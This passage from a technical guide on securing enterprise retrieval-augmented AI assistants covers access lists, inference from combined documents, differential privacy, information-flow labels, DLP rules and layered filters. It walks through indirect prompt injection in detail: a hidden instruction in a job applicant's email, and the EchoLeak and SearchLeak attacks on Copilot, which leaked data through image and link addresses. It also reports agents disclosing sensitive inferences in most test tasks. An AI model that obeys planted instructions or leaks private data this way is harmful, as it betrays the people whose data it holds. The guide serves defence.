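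Their remedy is to encrypt the deleted embeddings and destroy the key. This reduced recovery to zero and took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 embeddings. It works only if no copy of the key survives, and it can't protect a backup made before the encryption. The encrypted entries also remain in the search index, where they lowered the share of correct top-ten results to 90.4%, so the company should eventually rebuild the index without them.

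### Two readable documents and one salary

Suppose the engineer may read two reports about a five-person test laboratory. The March report gives the team's average salary as £60,000. The April report says that the laboratory manager has left and the average for the other four is £57,000. If nobody else's pay changed, the manager earned

5 × £60,000 − 4 × £57,000 = £72,000

Neither report states the manager's salary, and the engineer has permission to read both. If the engineer asks why the average fell, the assistant may calculate the salary and include it in its explanation. The engineer could have done this by hand, but only after noticing that the two reports could be combined.

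*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of inference with 1,000 invented tasks. In its opening example, an agent preparing an expense report combines a restaurant bill, a calendar entry, a recruiter's contact card and a search about employment contracts. It concludes that the employee may be looking for another job and puts this in a report for the employee's manager.

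Each task required between two and five tools, whose combined results supported a sensitive conclusion that the task didn't need and no single result supported. Six agents completed an average of 98.0% of the tasks but disclosed the conclusion in 88.6%. On a 100-point score combining task completion and non-disclosure, they averaged 20.4. Instructions to protect privacy raised the score by only about 3.4 points. On a separate test set, extra training raised it by 16.2 points, compared with 5.0 for instructions. Because every task made such an inference possible, the results don't show how often these leaks happen at work.

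An ACL can't solve this problem because it controls access to one item at a time. Listing dangerous combinations is also impractical, since the engineer's 100 readable documents form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and someone would have to review them again whenever a document changed. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* calls the problem unsolved in general. It recommends recording which sources contributed to each result and restricting combinations known to be sensitive. It also cites a system that tracks these dependencies and raised policy compliance from 48% to 93%.

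Changing what the company publishes in its pay reports is a better remedy than blocking the assistant from combining reports for small teams, because the engineer can still open both files.

### People who pool their access

Suppose the engineer may read only the March report and a colleague only the April one. Neither can calculate the salary alone, but they can do it together. If R(a) and R(b) are the documents that two people may read, their combined access is

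R(a) ∪ R(b)

If two people can each read one of two pieces of information that together reveal a fact, no permission system can stop them from sharing what they read. The company can only decide whether the fact is sensitive enough to justify withholding both pieces from people likely to share them.

On a service open to many customers, one person may be able to register several accounts, which multiplies the number of queries they can make under a per-account limit. In the PostgreSQL attack, recovering one social security number takes about 30 yes-or-no tests of two queries each. With a limit of 20 queries a day per account, that would take about three days with one account, or one day with three.

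Attackers could also use several accounts, adding documents to a shared index from one and watching the scores from another. Giving each customer a separate index and cache prevents this across customers, because one customer's accounts then can't affect another's results. Within a single customer, the service can apply limits to each verified person or to the whole organisation instead of to each account.

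### What limits, aggregation rules and noise can promise

Query limits slow bulk extraction and give the company time to notice unusual activity. They don't guarantee secrecy, since a single revealing answer may be enough. A limit low enough to stop 60 queries would also interfere with ordinary work.

An aggregation rule that limits published averages to groups of five or more would block the April figure for the laboratory. But if a team shrinks from ten people to nine, both averages would pass the rule and the same subtraction would still work. The company also has to compare overlapping reports, or avoid publishing new averages whenever someone leaves.

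Rounding helps a little. If both laboratory averages are rounded to the nearest £1,000, each can be wrong by up to £500, and the calculated salary by up to £4,500. The engineer still learns that the manager earned between £67,500 and £76,500.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise to a result. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of possible results S, a method M must satisfy

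Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. With ε = 1, one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2.7.

This works well for large groups. If the company caps salaries at £100,000 in the calculation and uses ε = 1, a standard method adds noise of about £100 to the average for 1,000 people. For the five-person laboratory, the noise would be about £20,000, which makes the average almost useless.

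The guarantee also weakens as the system releases more results. Ten results with ε = 0.1 each can add up to ε = 1. Colluding users can combine their results, so the company must count everyone's results against the same total. The guarantee covers one person's record, so it doesn't hide a fact about the whole group, such as a general pay cut.

Differential privacy is harder to apply to document search. Chakraborttii and colleagues tested this by adding noise to embeddings. At ε = 100, a setting that offers almost no formal protection, searches returned only 55.8% of the correct top-ten results. At ε = 10, they returned 0.4%. Xu and colleagues report that privacy methods for RAG commonly reduce usefulness, speed or search quality.

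*RAG Security and Privacy* (2025) suggests adding noise to the relevance scores that determine which documents the model receives. It argues that the model then can't leak more than the search did. This holds only if the model receives nothing that depends on the private collection beyond the list of chosen documents, but in ordinary RAG it also receives their text. If a memo is the only source of a company's severance terms, a correct answer reveals that the memo is in the collection. A differentially private system would have to give that answer with nearly the same probability whether or not the memo was there, so it couldn't reliably give the terms even to executives who are allowed to know them.

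## When a permitted reader's assistant is turned against them

Suppose the personnel manager asks the assistant to summarise the severance terms. The manager is one of eight people who may read the restructuring memo, so the search rightly returns it. It also returns a job applicant's email that mentions redundancy pay. The email contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to send the severance terms to the applicant. If the model follows the instruction and the assistant can send email, the terms leave the company.

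Every permission check worked, since the manager may read both the memo and the email, and the assistant searched with the manager's delegated permissions. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants text for the assistant to read instead of typing it into the chat. The assistant is again a confused deputy, this time using the manager's authority on behalf of an outsider.

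Whether the memo stays safe depends on three separate questions.

| Question | What the answer depends on | Memo | Applicant's email |
|---|---|---|---|
| May the manager read this? | The ACL | Yes | Yes |
| Should the assistant obey instructions in it? | Who wrote the text and what the manager asked for | No | No |
| May its contents go to the applicant? | Who is allowed to read it | No | Yes, the applicant wrote it |

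An ACL check at the search step controls only which documents a user can read. Liu and colleagues count blocking unauthorised retrieval and resisting prompt injection as separate outcomes in their review of RAG defences, so a good result on one is not evidence of a good result on the other.

Permissions limit the damage. An attack through the engineer's assistant could reach at most 2,000 chunks, while the same attack through an executive's assistant could reach 90,000.

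### Two attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot

Security companies have demonstrated such attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes one that Ravia's team at Aim Labs found. The attacker only had to send the victim an email. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, its text could make the model put sensitive information into a web address. The victim's browser then contacted the address automatically while displaying the answer.

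Three protections failed to stop EchoLeak. A classifier for prompt injections missed the email because the email's instructions appeared to be meant for the human recipient. A filter that removed outside links did not recognise every kind of link. The browser loaded images only from approved sites, but one of those sites could pass the request on to the attacker.

According to Ravia, the attack could have taken anything in the model's context, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had retrieved from the victim's mailbox, files and Teams messages. He knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented it. Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished fixing it in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had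 exploited the flaw in a real attack and customers did not need to act.

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes a similar attack in which the victim only had to click a link to a genuine Microsoft address. Copilot treated text inside the link as an instruction and searched with the victim's permissions, so the attacker could use the victim's access without signing in. The attacker could have taken emails, one-time security codes, meeting details and company files, including salary information. A check on retrieved documents would not have found the hostile text, because it was in the link.

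A Microsoft safeguard made dangerous content in an answer harmless, but only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, so by then it had already sent the data. As in EchoLeak, an approved site passed the request on.

Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, 11 days before Varonis' account, rates the flaw critical. It says that Microsoft had fully fixed the problem, customers did not need to do anything, and there was no known exploitation. Both attacks have therefore been publicly demonstrated, but neither has any publicly known victims. Real thefts might be hard to detect, though, because the access log would show a permitted user's assistant opening permitted files.

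The fixes did not end the problem. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an incident record with an AI-generated summary, lists another Copilot flaw found by Varonis, which attackers could also exploit through a specially written link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in August 2026.

### Limits on links, requests and sending

Willison, in a blog post, attributes EchoLeak to a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft. A company's assistant needs private data to be useful and can't avoid reading text from outsiders, so its ability to send data out is usually the easiest to restrict.

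Microsoft (2025), in *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, lists four ways out:

- An image in the answer, which the browser requests automatically from an outside site.
- A link with the data in its address, which works if the user clicks it.
- A tool that sends or publishes text.
- A tool call whose effect an outsider can observe. Whether the assistant makes the call can reveal one yes-or-no fact.

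Microsoft blocks some of these attacks with fixed rules, which don't depend on recognising the attack. But a rule blocks only what it covers, and both attacks got past a list of approved sites. Varonis recommends checking whether any approved site will fetch an address that a user supplies, and cleaning the answer before the browser displays any of it. The company could also load no outside images, and have software create the links to source documents from the search results so that the model never writes a web address.

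The company can require the manager's approval before the assistant sends an email. Microsoft's assistant in Outlook drafts a message, but the user has to send it. This works well when the manager can easily check the recipient and the text. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, because a browser doesn't ask for approval before loading an image. Frequent requests also lead people to approve without reading, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) calls confirmation fatigue.

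### Labels that follow the text

A ban on outside recipients would be too strict for a manager who writes to job applicants every day. Information-flow control is more selective, because it tracks which sources have influenced a message and checks those sources against the message's destination. Costa and colleagues attach two labels to each piece of text. One lists who may read it, and the other records whether it comes from a trusted source.

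When the model combines texts, the result may go only to people who may read all of them, as with stored summaries. It is also untrusted if any of the texts was untrusted. If S is the set of people allowed to read the combined text and R is the set of recipients, the software permits sending only if

R ⊆ S

A further rule can forbid any important action, such as a payment, when untrusted text has influenced the decision.

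In the example, the software would apply the labels like this:

1. The search returns the memo, labelled as trusted and readable by eight people.
2. It also returns the applicant's email, labelled as untrusted and readable by the manager and the applicant.
3. The model reads both. The manager is the only person on both lists, so anything the model now writes has S = {manager} and is untrusted.
4. The hidden instruction fools the model, which proposes an email to the applicant. Here R = {applicant}, who is not in S, so the software blocks it.
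5. The model writes a summary for the manager. Here R = {manager}, so the software displays it.

The check works even though the model obeyed the attacker. Paraphrasing doesn't defeat it either, because the label depends on what the model read, not on the words it wrote. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes such a checker, which intercepts each outgoing call, compares the destination with the records the agent has read, and returns only "safe" or "blocked", since an explanation could itself reveal information.

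#### When the labels become too strict

Now suppose the manager wants to send the summary to the finance director, who may also read the memo. The applicant's email is still in the model's context, so S contains only the manager, and the software blocks a legitimate message. As an agent reads more, its text accumulates so many labels that they stop being useful, a general problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion.

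Fides, a system by Costa and colleagues, reduces this problem. It can store an untrusted email outside the main model's context and give the model a placeholder. If the task depends on the email, a separate model with no tools reads it and returns a limited result, such as yes or no, which is too short to carry an instruction. In the example, the email would no longer affect the label on the summary, so the manager could send the summary to the finance director.

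The researchers tested Fides on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with prompt injections. With GPT-4o as the model, an ordinary agent carried out 152 of the injected instructions, and Fides without its policy checks carried out 21. With the checks switched on, neither carried out any.

The zero depends on favourable labelling, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the collection used it. A company can't know in advance which fields attackers will choose. The checks also stopped many legitimate tasks, as the completion rates without attacks show.

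| Type of task | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with checks | Fides with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four types, Fides completed 50% of tasks, while the ordinary agent completed 42% with checks and 84% without them. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, Fides' lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. GPT-4o and o1 are both old, and newer models may handle the placeholders better. Some of the loss would remain with any model, because many banking tasks required the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

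The method also misses some leaks because it tracks text that the model passes on but not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that existing methods can be too slow for agents that must respond quickly.

#### The screen as a destination

The main version of Fides checks tool calls but treats a reply to the user as harmless. EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent data out through the displayed reply. *SPA* (2026), a more recent design, checks each item before displaying it and removes those that fail.

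Even that check works only if the software correctly identifies where the reply will go. The manager may read the severance terms, so displaying them as text is fine. But if the reply includes an image whose address contains the terms, the manager's browser will also send them to whoever runs the site hosting the image. The software therefore has to treat that site as another recipient.

#### A version for developers

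In May 2026, Microsoft added Fides, an experimental feature, to its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that reads bug reports from the public. A malicious report contains instructions to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a comment. The agent may open the file, but the file's contents are labelled private and the comment tool accepts only public material, so the software blocks the post. The software can also let a person approve or reject the action.

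The toolkit has only three levels of confidentiality: public, private and personal identity. Those levels can keep the memo off a public website, but they can't distinguish an email to the finance director from one to the engineer. For that, the company would need labels that list the permitted readers.

The toolkit also treats data from an unlabelled source as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets to label the memo's source removes the protection without getting an error message. This default is contrary to Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. Microsoft is asking developers whether to make it stricter.

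### Hiding the question from the model that answers it

Cherubin and Paverd (2025), in *Highlight & Summarize*, address the reverse situation, in which a company trusts its documents but not its users. For example, a customer might try to make a shop's chatbot promise a discount. Their system works in three steps:

1. A highlighter reads the question and the retrieved documents and selects relevant passages.
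2. Ordinary software checks that each passage is an exact, continuous extract of at least a minimum length, and that no two overlap.
3. A summariser, which never receives the question, writes an answer from those passages alone.

A hostile question can still manipulate the highlighter, but the highlighter can pass on only text that is already in the documents, which greatly reduces the attacker's choices. A document of N tokens has at most N × K continuous passages of up to K tokens, or 10 million when N = 10,000 and K = 1,000. A freely written prompt of 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. One harmful passage would still be enough for an attack, but the company can search its documents for such passages in advance.

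Requiring selections of at least five consecutive words prevents an attacker from assembling a new sentence out of scattered words. In one example, a document on expenses contains all the words of "You won a $10 voucher", but in different places, so the rule blocks that sentence.

Cherubin and Paverd tried 1,028 prompts that had succeeded in a public hacking contest. The prompts made an ordinary RAG system call a forbidden email tool 81% of the time. They fooled the highlighter 93% of the time but never made the summariser call the tool.

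The table compares ordinary RAG with the version of the system that answered most accurately. A language model judged whether the answers were correct.

| Result | Ordinary RAG | Highlight and Summarize |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, invented documents | 94% | 95% |
| Correct answers, biomedical documents | 86% | 89% |
| Unanswerable questions declined | 24% | 1% |
| Average time per question | 0.8 s | 8.7 s |

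The system answers factual questions well but almost never declines a question when the documents contain no answer. Another version declined 40% of such questions. The design also can't handle requests that need reasoning. If someone asks for the total of annual leave and public holidays, the summariser receives both figures but nothing to indicate that it should add them.

The design would not protect the personnel manager, because the hostile text is in a retrieved email. The highlighter could select the hidden instruction and pass it to the summariser word for word. The design would not replace permissions either. If the search returned the memo to the engineer's assistant, the highlighter would select the severance terms and the summariser would state them. Cherubin and Paverd exclude both planted text and the extraction of private information from their aims. Their design is better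 suited to a public chatbot that answers from published documents.

### Rules that keep documents away from the assistant

In Microsoft 365, a company can attach a sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", to a file or email. An administrator can then write a data-loss-prevention (DLP) rule that stops Copilot from using anything with that label, even when the person asking is allowed to read it. This control is separate from ACLs and chat filters.

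| Control | What the decision depends on | Effect on the personnel manager |
|---|---|---|
| ACL | The reader's identity | May open the memo |
| Sensitivity label and DLP rule | The label on the memo | May open the memo, but Copilot can't summarise it |
| Chat filter | The words of the question or answer | May be unable to discuss severance at all |

*Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* describes a test in which an administrator labelled a message about an invented project and then asked Copilot about it. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents. Confirming that the message existed did no harm in this case, because the administrator had written it.

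When a DLP rule works, it gives strong protection against prompt injection, because a hostile email can't make the model reveal a memo that never enters the prompt. But the manager also loses the assistant's help with the memo, so the rule is best for the few documents that would do serious harm if leaked. *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026* (Redmond, 2026) lists DLP among the recommended preparations for Copilot, which by then had more than 30 million paid users.

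#### What failed in early 2026

Microsoft confirmed that such a rule failed in early 2026, when Copilot Chat summarised emails labelled confidential despite active DLP rules (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). The problem came to light on 21 January. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes it to a code error that affected the Sent Items and Drafts folders. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* reports that inboxes were unaffected and that Microsoft has released a fix.

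*Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (Intelligibberish, 2026) reports Microsoft's statement that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. Some headlines suggested that Copilot had shown people each other's confidential mail. Intelligibberish is a minor site, but the statement fits the other accounts, since drafts and sent messages normally belong to the person asking. The mailbox permissions apparently held, but the rule that should have kept labelled emails from Copilot failed.

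The failure still mattered because companies had used the rule to keep this text out of an AI system, and once the text was in a prompt, an attacker could have tried to extract it with a hostile email. The rule worked for one folder but not another, which violates complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement to check every access. A company can test for this by placing a harmless labelled message in every folder and file store the assistant searches, then asking the assistant about each one.

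### What injection detectors add

The ACL has already allowed the personnel manager to read both the memo and the email. An injection detector instead judges whether the assistant should obey the email. It is more likely to get this right than to judge permissions correctly, because a hidden instruction to send data to a stranger is suspicious no matter who receives it, while the engineer's permission to read the memo depends on facts outside the text.

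Malicious instructions are hard to detect because ordinary business email is full of instructions. "Please send the figures to our accountant" may be a routine request or an attack. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier by resembling a message to a human. A stricter detector would catch more such emails but also raise more false alarms, which are already a problem when attacks are rare.

Developers can also try to make the model less likely to obey injected instructions. With Microsoft's Spotlighting method, they mark retrieved text, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tell the model not to follow instructions in marked text. Microsoft describes both this method and its detectors as probabilistic, meaning that they make an attack less likely to succeed but can't guarantee to stop it. It designs its products on the assumption that some injections will succeed.

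A detector is therefore useful alongside destination limits but a poor substitute for them. It can remove many hostile emails before they disrupt the manager's work, and the security team can learn from its alerts that somebody is attacking the company.

A detector can also catch attacks that send nothing out. Suppose the applicant's hidden text tells the assistant to report severance of six weeks' pay per year of service instead of three. The false summary goes only to the manager, who is permitted to read everything in it, so both the ACL and the destination check allow it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that injected text can still corrupt a summary under their main policy. They suggest a stricter rule that also requires the content to come from trusted sources, but this would stop the assistant from summarising any email from an outsider. If the company wants those summaries, it has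 to rely on a detector that may miss the attack and on the manager checking the figure against the memo.

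## Combining the controls and testing the result

A company that combines permissions with guardrails has to decide what order they run in and what happens when one breaks. A control fails closed if the system refuses the request when the control stops working, and fails open if the system carries on without it. Failing closed is safer for confidential documents, but it helps only when the software detects the fault. An expired token causes an error, but a forgotten filter or a wrong label doesn't, so a later step has to catch those mistakes.

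### One request from sign-in to log

The table follows the engineer's question about severance. The middle column gives the safest behaviour when a step stops working, and the last column shows what could still catch a mistake that raises no error.

| Step | If the step stops working | If it makes a silent mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verify the engineer's identity | Closed: refuse the question | Nothing automatic, because every later check uses the same identity |
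| 2. Resolve the engineer's permissions | Closed: refuse the question | Step 4, if it looks up the groups again |
| 3. Restrict the search to permitted chunks | Closed: return no results | Step 4 |
| 4. Recheck each document before assembling the prompt | Closed: drop the document | An output filter, if the text looks confidential |
| 5. Label each chunk with its permitted readers and whether its source is trusted | Closed: treat unlabelled text as restricted and untrusted | An injection detector, or a fixed list of destinations |
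| 6. Generate the answer | Closed if the model is unavailable, open if hostile text manipulates it | Step 7 |
| 7. Check the answer and its destination | Closed: hold the answer back | The log, after the damage |
| 8. Log the request | Closed for restricted files; open may be acceptable for the handbook | A person who notices the gap |

Misidentifying the user does the most harm. If step 1 mistakes the engineer for the personnel manager, the later steps will apply the manager's permissions and release the memo, even if they work correctly.

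Step 4 can correct an outdated permission in step 3 only if it checks live permissions instead of the same copied ACL.

Step 6 is different because a manipulated model still returns fluent text and no error message. The software can't make the model fail closed in that case, so it has to check the model's output.

#### Where to check an action

Surapani and colleagues describe a user asking an assistant to summarise the week's meetings. One calendar invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The model proposes to open the salary record, but software outside the model blocks this because the task only gave the assistant permission to read the calendar. The block doesn't depend on recognising the invitation as an attack.

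The location of that check affects what it can stop. Software that manages the whole task records where the request came from, so a check there can connect the proposed email to the invitation, although a second agent might bypass it by calling the email service directly. A check at the email service covers every call, but it receives only a valid token and an outside address, so it can't distinguish this message from one the user wanted. The company therefore needs a check in both places.

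#### What to log

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full inputs, outputs and tool calls. An attacker usually needs several attempts to get an injection right, so failed tool calls can give the company an early warning.

Darapaneni and colleagues suggest preventing the log from leaking confidential text by keeping the structure of each request and replacing most of the text with hashes, short fingerprints computed from it. The log would record which chunks the search returned, whether the permission filter ran, and which versions of the model and its instructions were used. It would keep the text only when somebody stored or relied on the answer, or when a check flagged it, and would delete that text sooner than the rest of the log. For the company, the most useful figure is the share of searches that ran with the permission filter.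 If it is below 100%, there is an unprotected route to the index, even if nobody has used it to read the memo.

### Which control deals with which threat

| Threat | Main control | Supporting control |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden document: the engineer asks about the memo | Permission filter on the search | Live check before prompt assembly |
| Stale permission: someone who has left the project asks | Live check before prompt assembly | Frequent copying of ACLs and short-lived tokens |
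| Mislabelled file: a manager saves the memo in an open folder | Review by the people responsible for the files | Output filter that ignores the label and judges the text |
| Hostile document: an applicant's email contains hidden instructions | Limits on tools and destinations | Injection detector |
| Harmful topic: an employee asks for an abusive message | Input and output filters | The model's own training to refuse |
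| Inference by combination: two averages reveal one salary | Changes to what the company publishes | Query limits and review of the logs |

Guardrails are the main control for one of the six threats and support the main control for two others. For mislabelled files and inference by combination, the main control is a human decision about documents. Surapani and colleagues found no family of mechanisms that does more than partly limit what someone can learn by combining permitted information.

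Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate the first row with a simple model of layered defenses, in which they assume each layer's chance of stopping each kind of request. Attempts to retrieve a forbidden document always get past the language model's training, the input classifier and the output classifier, but a permission check on documents reduces their success rate to 2%. Because these figures are assumed, they are not evidence of how well any product works. The exercise is still worth copying because it makes designers consider whether each layer has any information about the threat it is supposed to stop.

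Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their survey. Injection detectors and model training can reduce harmful behaviour once hostile text reaches the model, but neither prevents someone from planting the text or extracting private documents. Most of the attack papers in the survey involve planting material in the document collection, but only four of the 56 defence papers focus mainly on protecting it, for instance by checking where a document came from.

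### Why two filters may protect no better than one

If filter A misses 10% of forbidden questions and filter B also misses 10%, it is tempting to multiply the two and expect only 1% to pass both. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A has missed)

The second factor is 10% only if the two filters' mistakes are unrelated. If both filters miss exactly the same questions, the factor is 100% and the second filter adds no protection.

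Unrelated mistakes are rare when the filters share a weakness. Suppose a tenth of the forbidden questions are in a language that both filters handle badly. Each filter misses 5% of the English questions and 60% of the others, or 10.5% overall. Multiplying the overall rates predicts that 1.1% will pass both. But even if the filters' mistakes are unrelated within each language, the true figure is

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.60² ≈ 3.8%

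That is more than three times the prediction, and almost all of it comes from the second language.

Darapaneni and colleagues give language as one reason controls fail together. Classifiers trained on English miss attacks in Hindi, and an output filter is likely to miss the same Hindi text that the input filter missed. Controls can also fail together when they use related models. If the company uses one provider's model to write answers and a closely related model to judge them, wording that causes errors in the first may also cause errors in the second.

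In the same illustrative model, false alarms from the input and output filters add up to block 4.9% of legitimate requests. A second filter that shares the first one's weakness can therefore annoy staff without protecting much more text.

A permission check and a content filter work better together than two controls that depend on the same thing. The permission check relies on a document's access label, while the filter relies on wording, so translating a question into Swahili may get it past the filter but does not affect the permission check.

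### The engineer's question under four designs

The company could build its assistant with neither kind of control, one of them, or both. The memo's ACL is correct in every column except the last, where someone has mislabelled the memo as public.

| Design | Engineer | Personnel manager | Engineer, with the memo mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | Gets the severance terms | Gets the terms | Gets the terms |
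| Guardrails only | Usually gets a refusal, sometimes the terms | Usually gets a refusal too | Usually gets a refusal, sometimes the terms |
| Permissions only | Gets the handbook's page on notice periods | Gets the terms | Gets the terms |
| Both | Gets the handbook's page | Gets the terms, unless a filter raises a false alarm | Usually gets a refusal, sometimes the terms |

When the label is correct, permissions alone give both people the right answer. Guardrails alone give both the same result, unless the application turns off the severance filter for personnel staff. The design with both controls also needs this exception, or the filter will block the manager even though the ACL allows access.

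The wrong label defeats the permission check but doesn't affect a filter that doesn't use the label. Only the two designs with guardrails might still block the answer, and only if somebody has set up a filter for severance terms. A filter for abusive language would let the answer through.

A rough calculation shows how much the combination could help. Assume that 2% of restricted files are mislabelled as public, that the filter misses 5% of forbidden answers, and that the two kinds of mistake are unrelated. Of 1,000 forbidden questions, the number that leak is:

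- 1,000 with neither control
- 50 with guardrails only
- 20 with permissions only
- 1 with both.

The mistakes are probably somewhat related. A memo titled "Planning notes", with no names and no confidentiality notice, is easier for a manager to save in the wrong folder and harder for a filter to recognise. The true figure for both controls is then between 1 and 20.

The company can also accidentally make both controls depend on the same label. To reduce false alarms, it might run the severance filter only when the search returns a file labelled confidential. The mislabelled memo wouldn't trigger the filter, so one wrong label would defeat both controls. Running the filter on every answer avoids this, but it also blocks more questions.

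### What official guidance recommends

OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its *Top 10 for LLM Applications* on 3 August. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by a security vendor, quotes the edition's central advice: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." OWASP tells developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

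An entry called Hidden Context Exposure applies this to everything in the prompt that the user doesn't see. It advises developers to assume that "hidden context is discoverable" and to treat none of it as secret. By that standard, the company should count the memo as disclosed once it enters the engineer's prompt, whatever the model then says. SecureFlag, a security training company, explains that the real problem is usually the underlying faults that a leaked prompt reveals, including "reliance on the LLM to enforce critical controls", rather than the prompt's wording.

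For RAG, OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* recommends a "permission-aware vector database" when groups with different access share a database. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition keeps this entry with the same scope.

OWASP ranks the risks mainly by a vote among practitioners, but for the first time it gave a quarter of the weight to 7,714 recorded incidents. Disclosure of sensitive information came second by both measures. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low number of prompt injection incidents to better defences, though undetected attacks could also explain part of it.

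The UK's National Cyber Security Centre takes a similar position. In its December 2025 article, David C calls for "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards that constrain the actions of the system". He warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction, and against products that claim to stop prompt injection altogether. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

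David C also repeats a rule from an online discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. The rule is that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. An assistant that has read the job applicant's email could then no longer open the restructuring memo, even for the personnel manager. This rule is stricter than checking where the answer will go, which would still let the manager have a summary of both documents. It is also much simpler to enforce, and is better suited to an assistant that sorts incoming mail than to one that helps with a manager's whole job.

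NIST's guidance supports the same design less directly. Its 2014 guide to attribute-based access control separated the point where access is decided from the point where it is enforced, and its general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers access enforcement for any system. *RAG Security & PBAC*, an unofficial reference site, maps permission-filtered retrieval to two of those controls, AC-3 and AC-4. Surapani and colleagues match NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework and a 2026 concept paper from its cybersecurity centre to only one of their seven requirements for authorising agents, a tamper-resistant record of what happened. They found no standard from any organisation for deploying run-time enforcement.

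*Securing LLM Backed Systems* (2024) recommended that developers keep language models out of authorisation decisions and deny access by default. Models have improved greatly since then, but the advice to enforce authorisation outside the model hasn't changed.

### When less is enough

Some assistants need only some of these controls. OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* sorts 191 testable requirements into three levels. Level 1 applies to every AI system, including low-risk internal tools. Level 2 is for systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and Level 3 is for critical infrastructure and other likely targets of sophisticated attacks. The company's assistant belongs at Level 2 at least, because it searches personnel files.

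If the company also runs a public assistant that answers from its published product manuals, the assistant can search all of them without checking who is asking, because anyone may read them. The company must still control who can add documents, since someone who planted a false manual could mislead customers. It will probably also want filters for abuse and irrelevant topics.

An engineer who is the only user of an assistant that searches their own notes doesn't need an ACL on each chunk. But if the notes include emails from other people, and the assistant can send messages or load web pages, the engineer needs the same destination limits as the personnel manager.

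A small team whose members are all allowed to read the same files can use one index and a single check at sign-in. Surapani and colleagues consider verified identity and run-time enforcement essential for a single organisation with one agent and a fixed set of tools. They also recommend logging, but say that rules for passing authority between agents can wait.

These exemptions no longer hold when the conditions that justify them change. A team's shared index becomes unsafe as soon as someone adds a file that one member may not read, and no error message will appear. The company could have the indexing software reject any file whose ACL differs from the team's.

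### A test plan

**Marked documents.** The testers write documents containing invented facts that nobody could guess, such as a severance rate of 4.7 weeks for "Project Lantern", and block ordinary test users from reading them. If "4.7 weeks" appears in the prompt the system builds for one of these users, the system has leaked, because the model could not have known the figure already. The testers should also check answers for paraphrases, such as "a little under five weeks". They should put marked documents in every file store the assistant searches and link to some of them from open pages.

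Testers should ask the same questions from a separate account that has permission to read the document. If that account can't retrieve the 4.7 figure either, the indexing software may have skipped the document, and the absence of leaks doesn't show that the access controls work.

In a paired test, an engineer and the personnel manager ask the same question, and the system passes only if the manager gets the answer and the engineer doesn't. Like the paired benchmarks for agents, this test gives no credit to a system that always refuses. Some pairs should reverse the roles, using a design note that the engineer may read and the manager may not. Otherwise, a system could pass every pair with a filter that blocks anything about pay for everyone except personnel staff.

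AppSec Labs, a security testing firm, also uses two accounts with different documents. Its testers vary the phrasing so that the search has to match the content of a document instead of its name.

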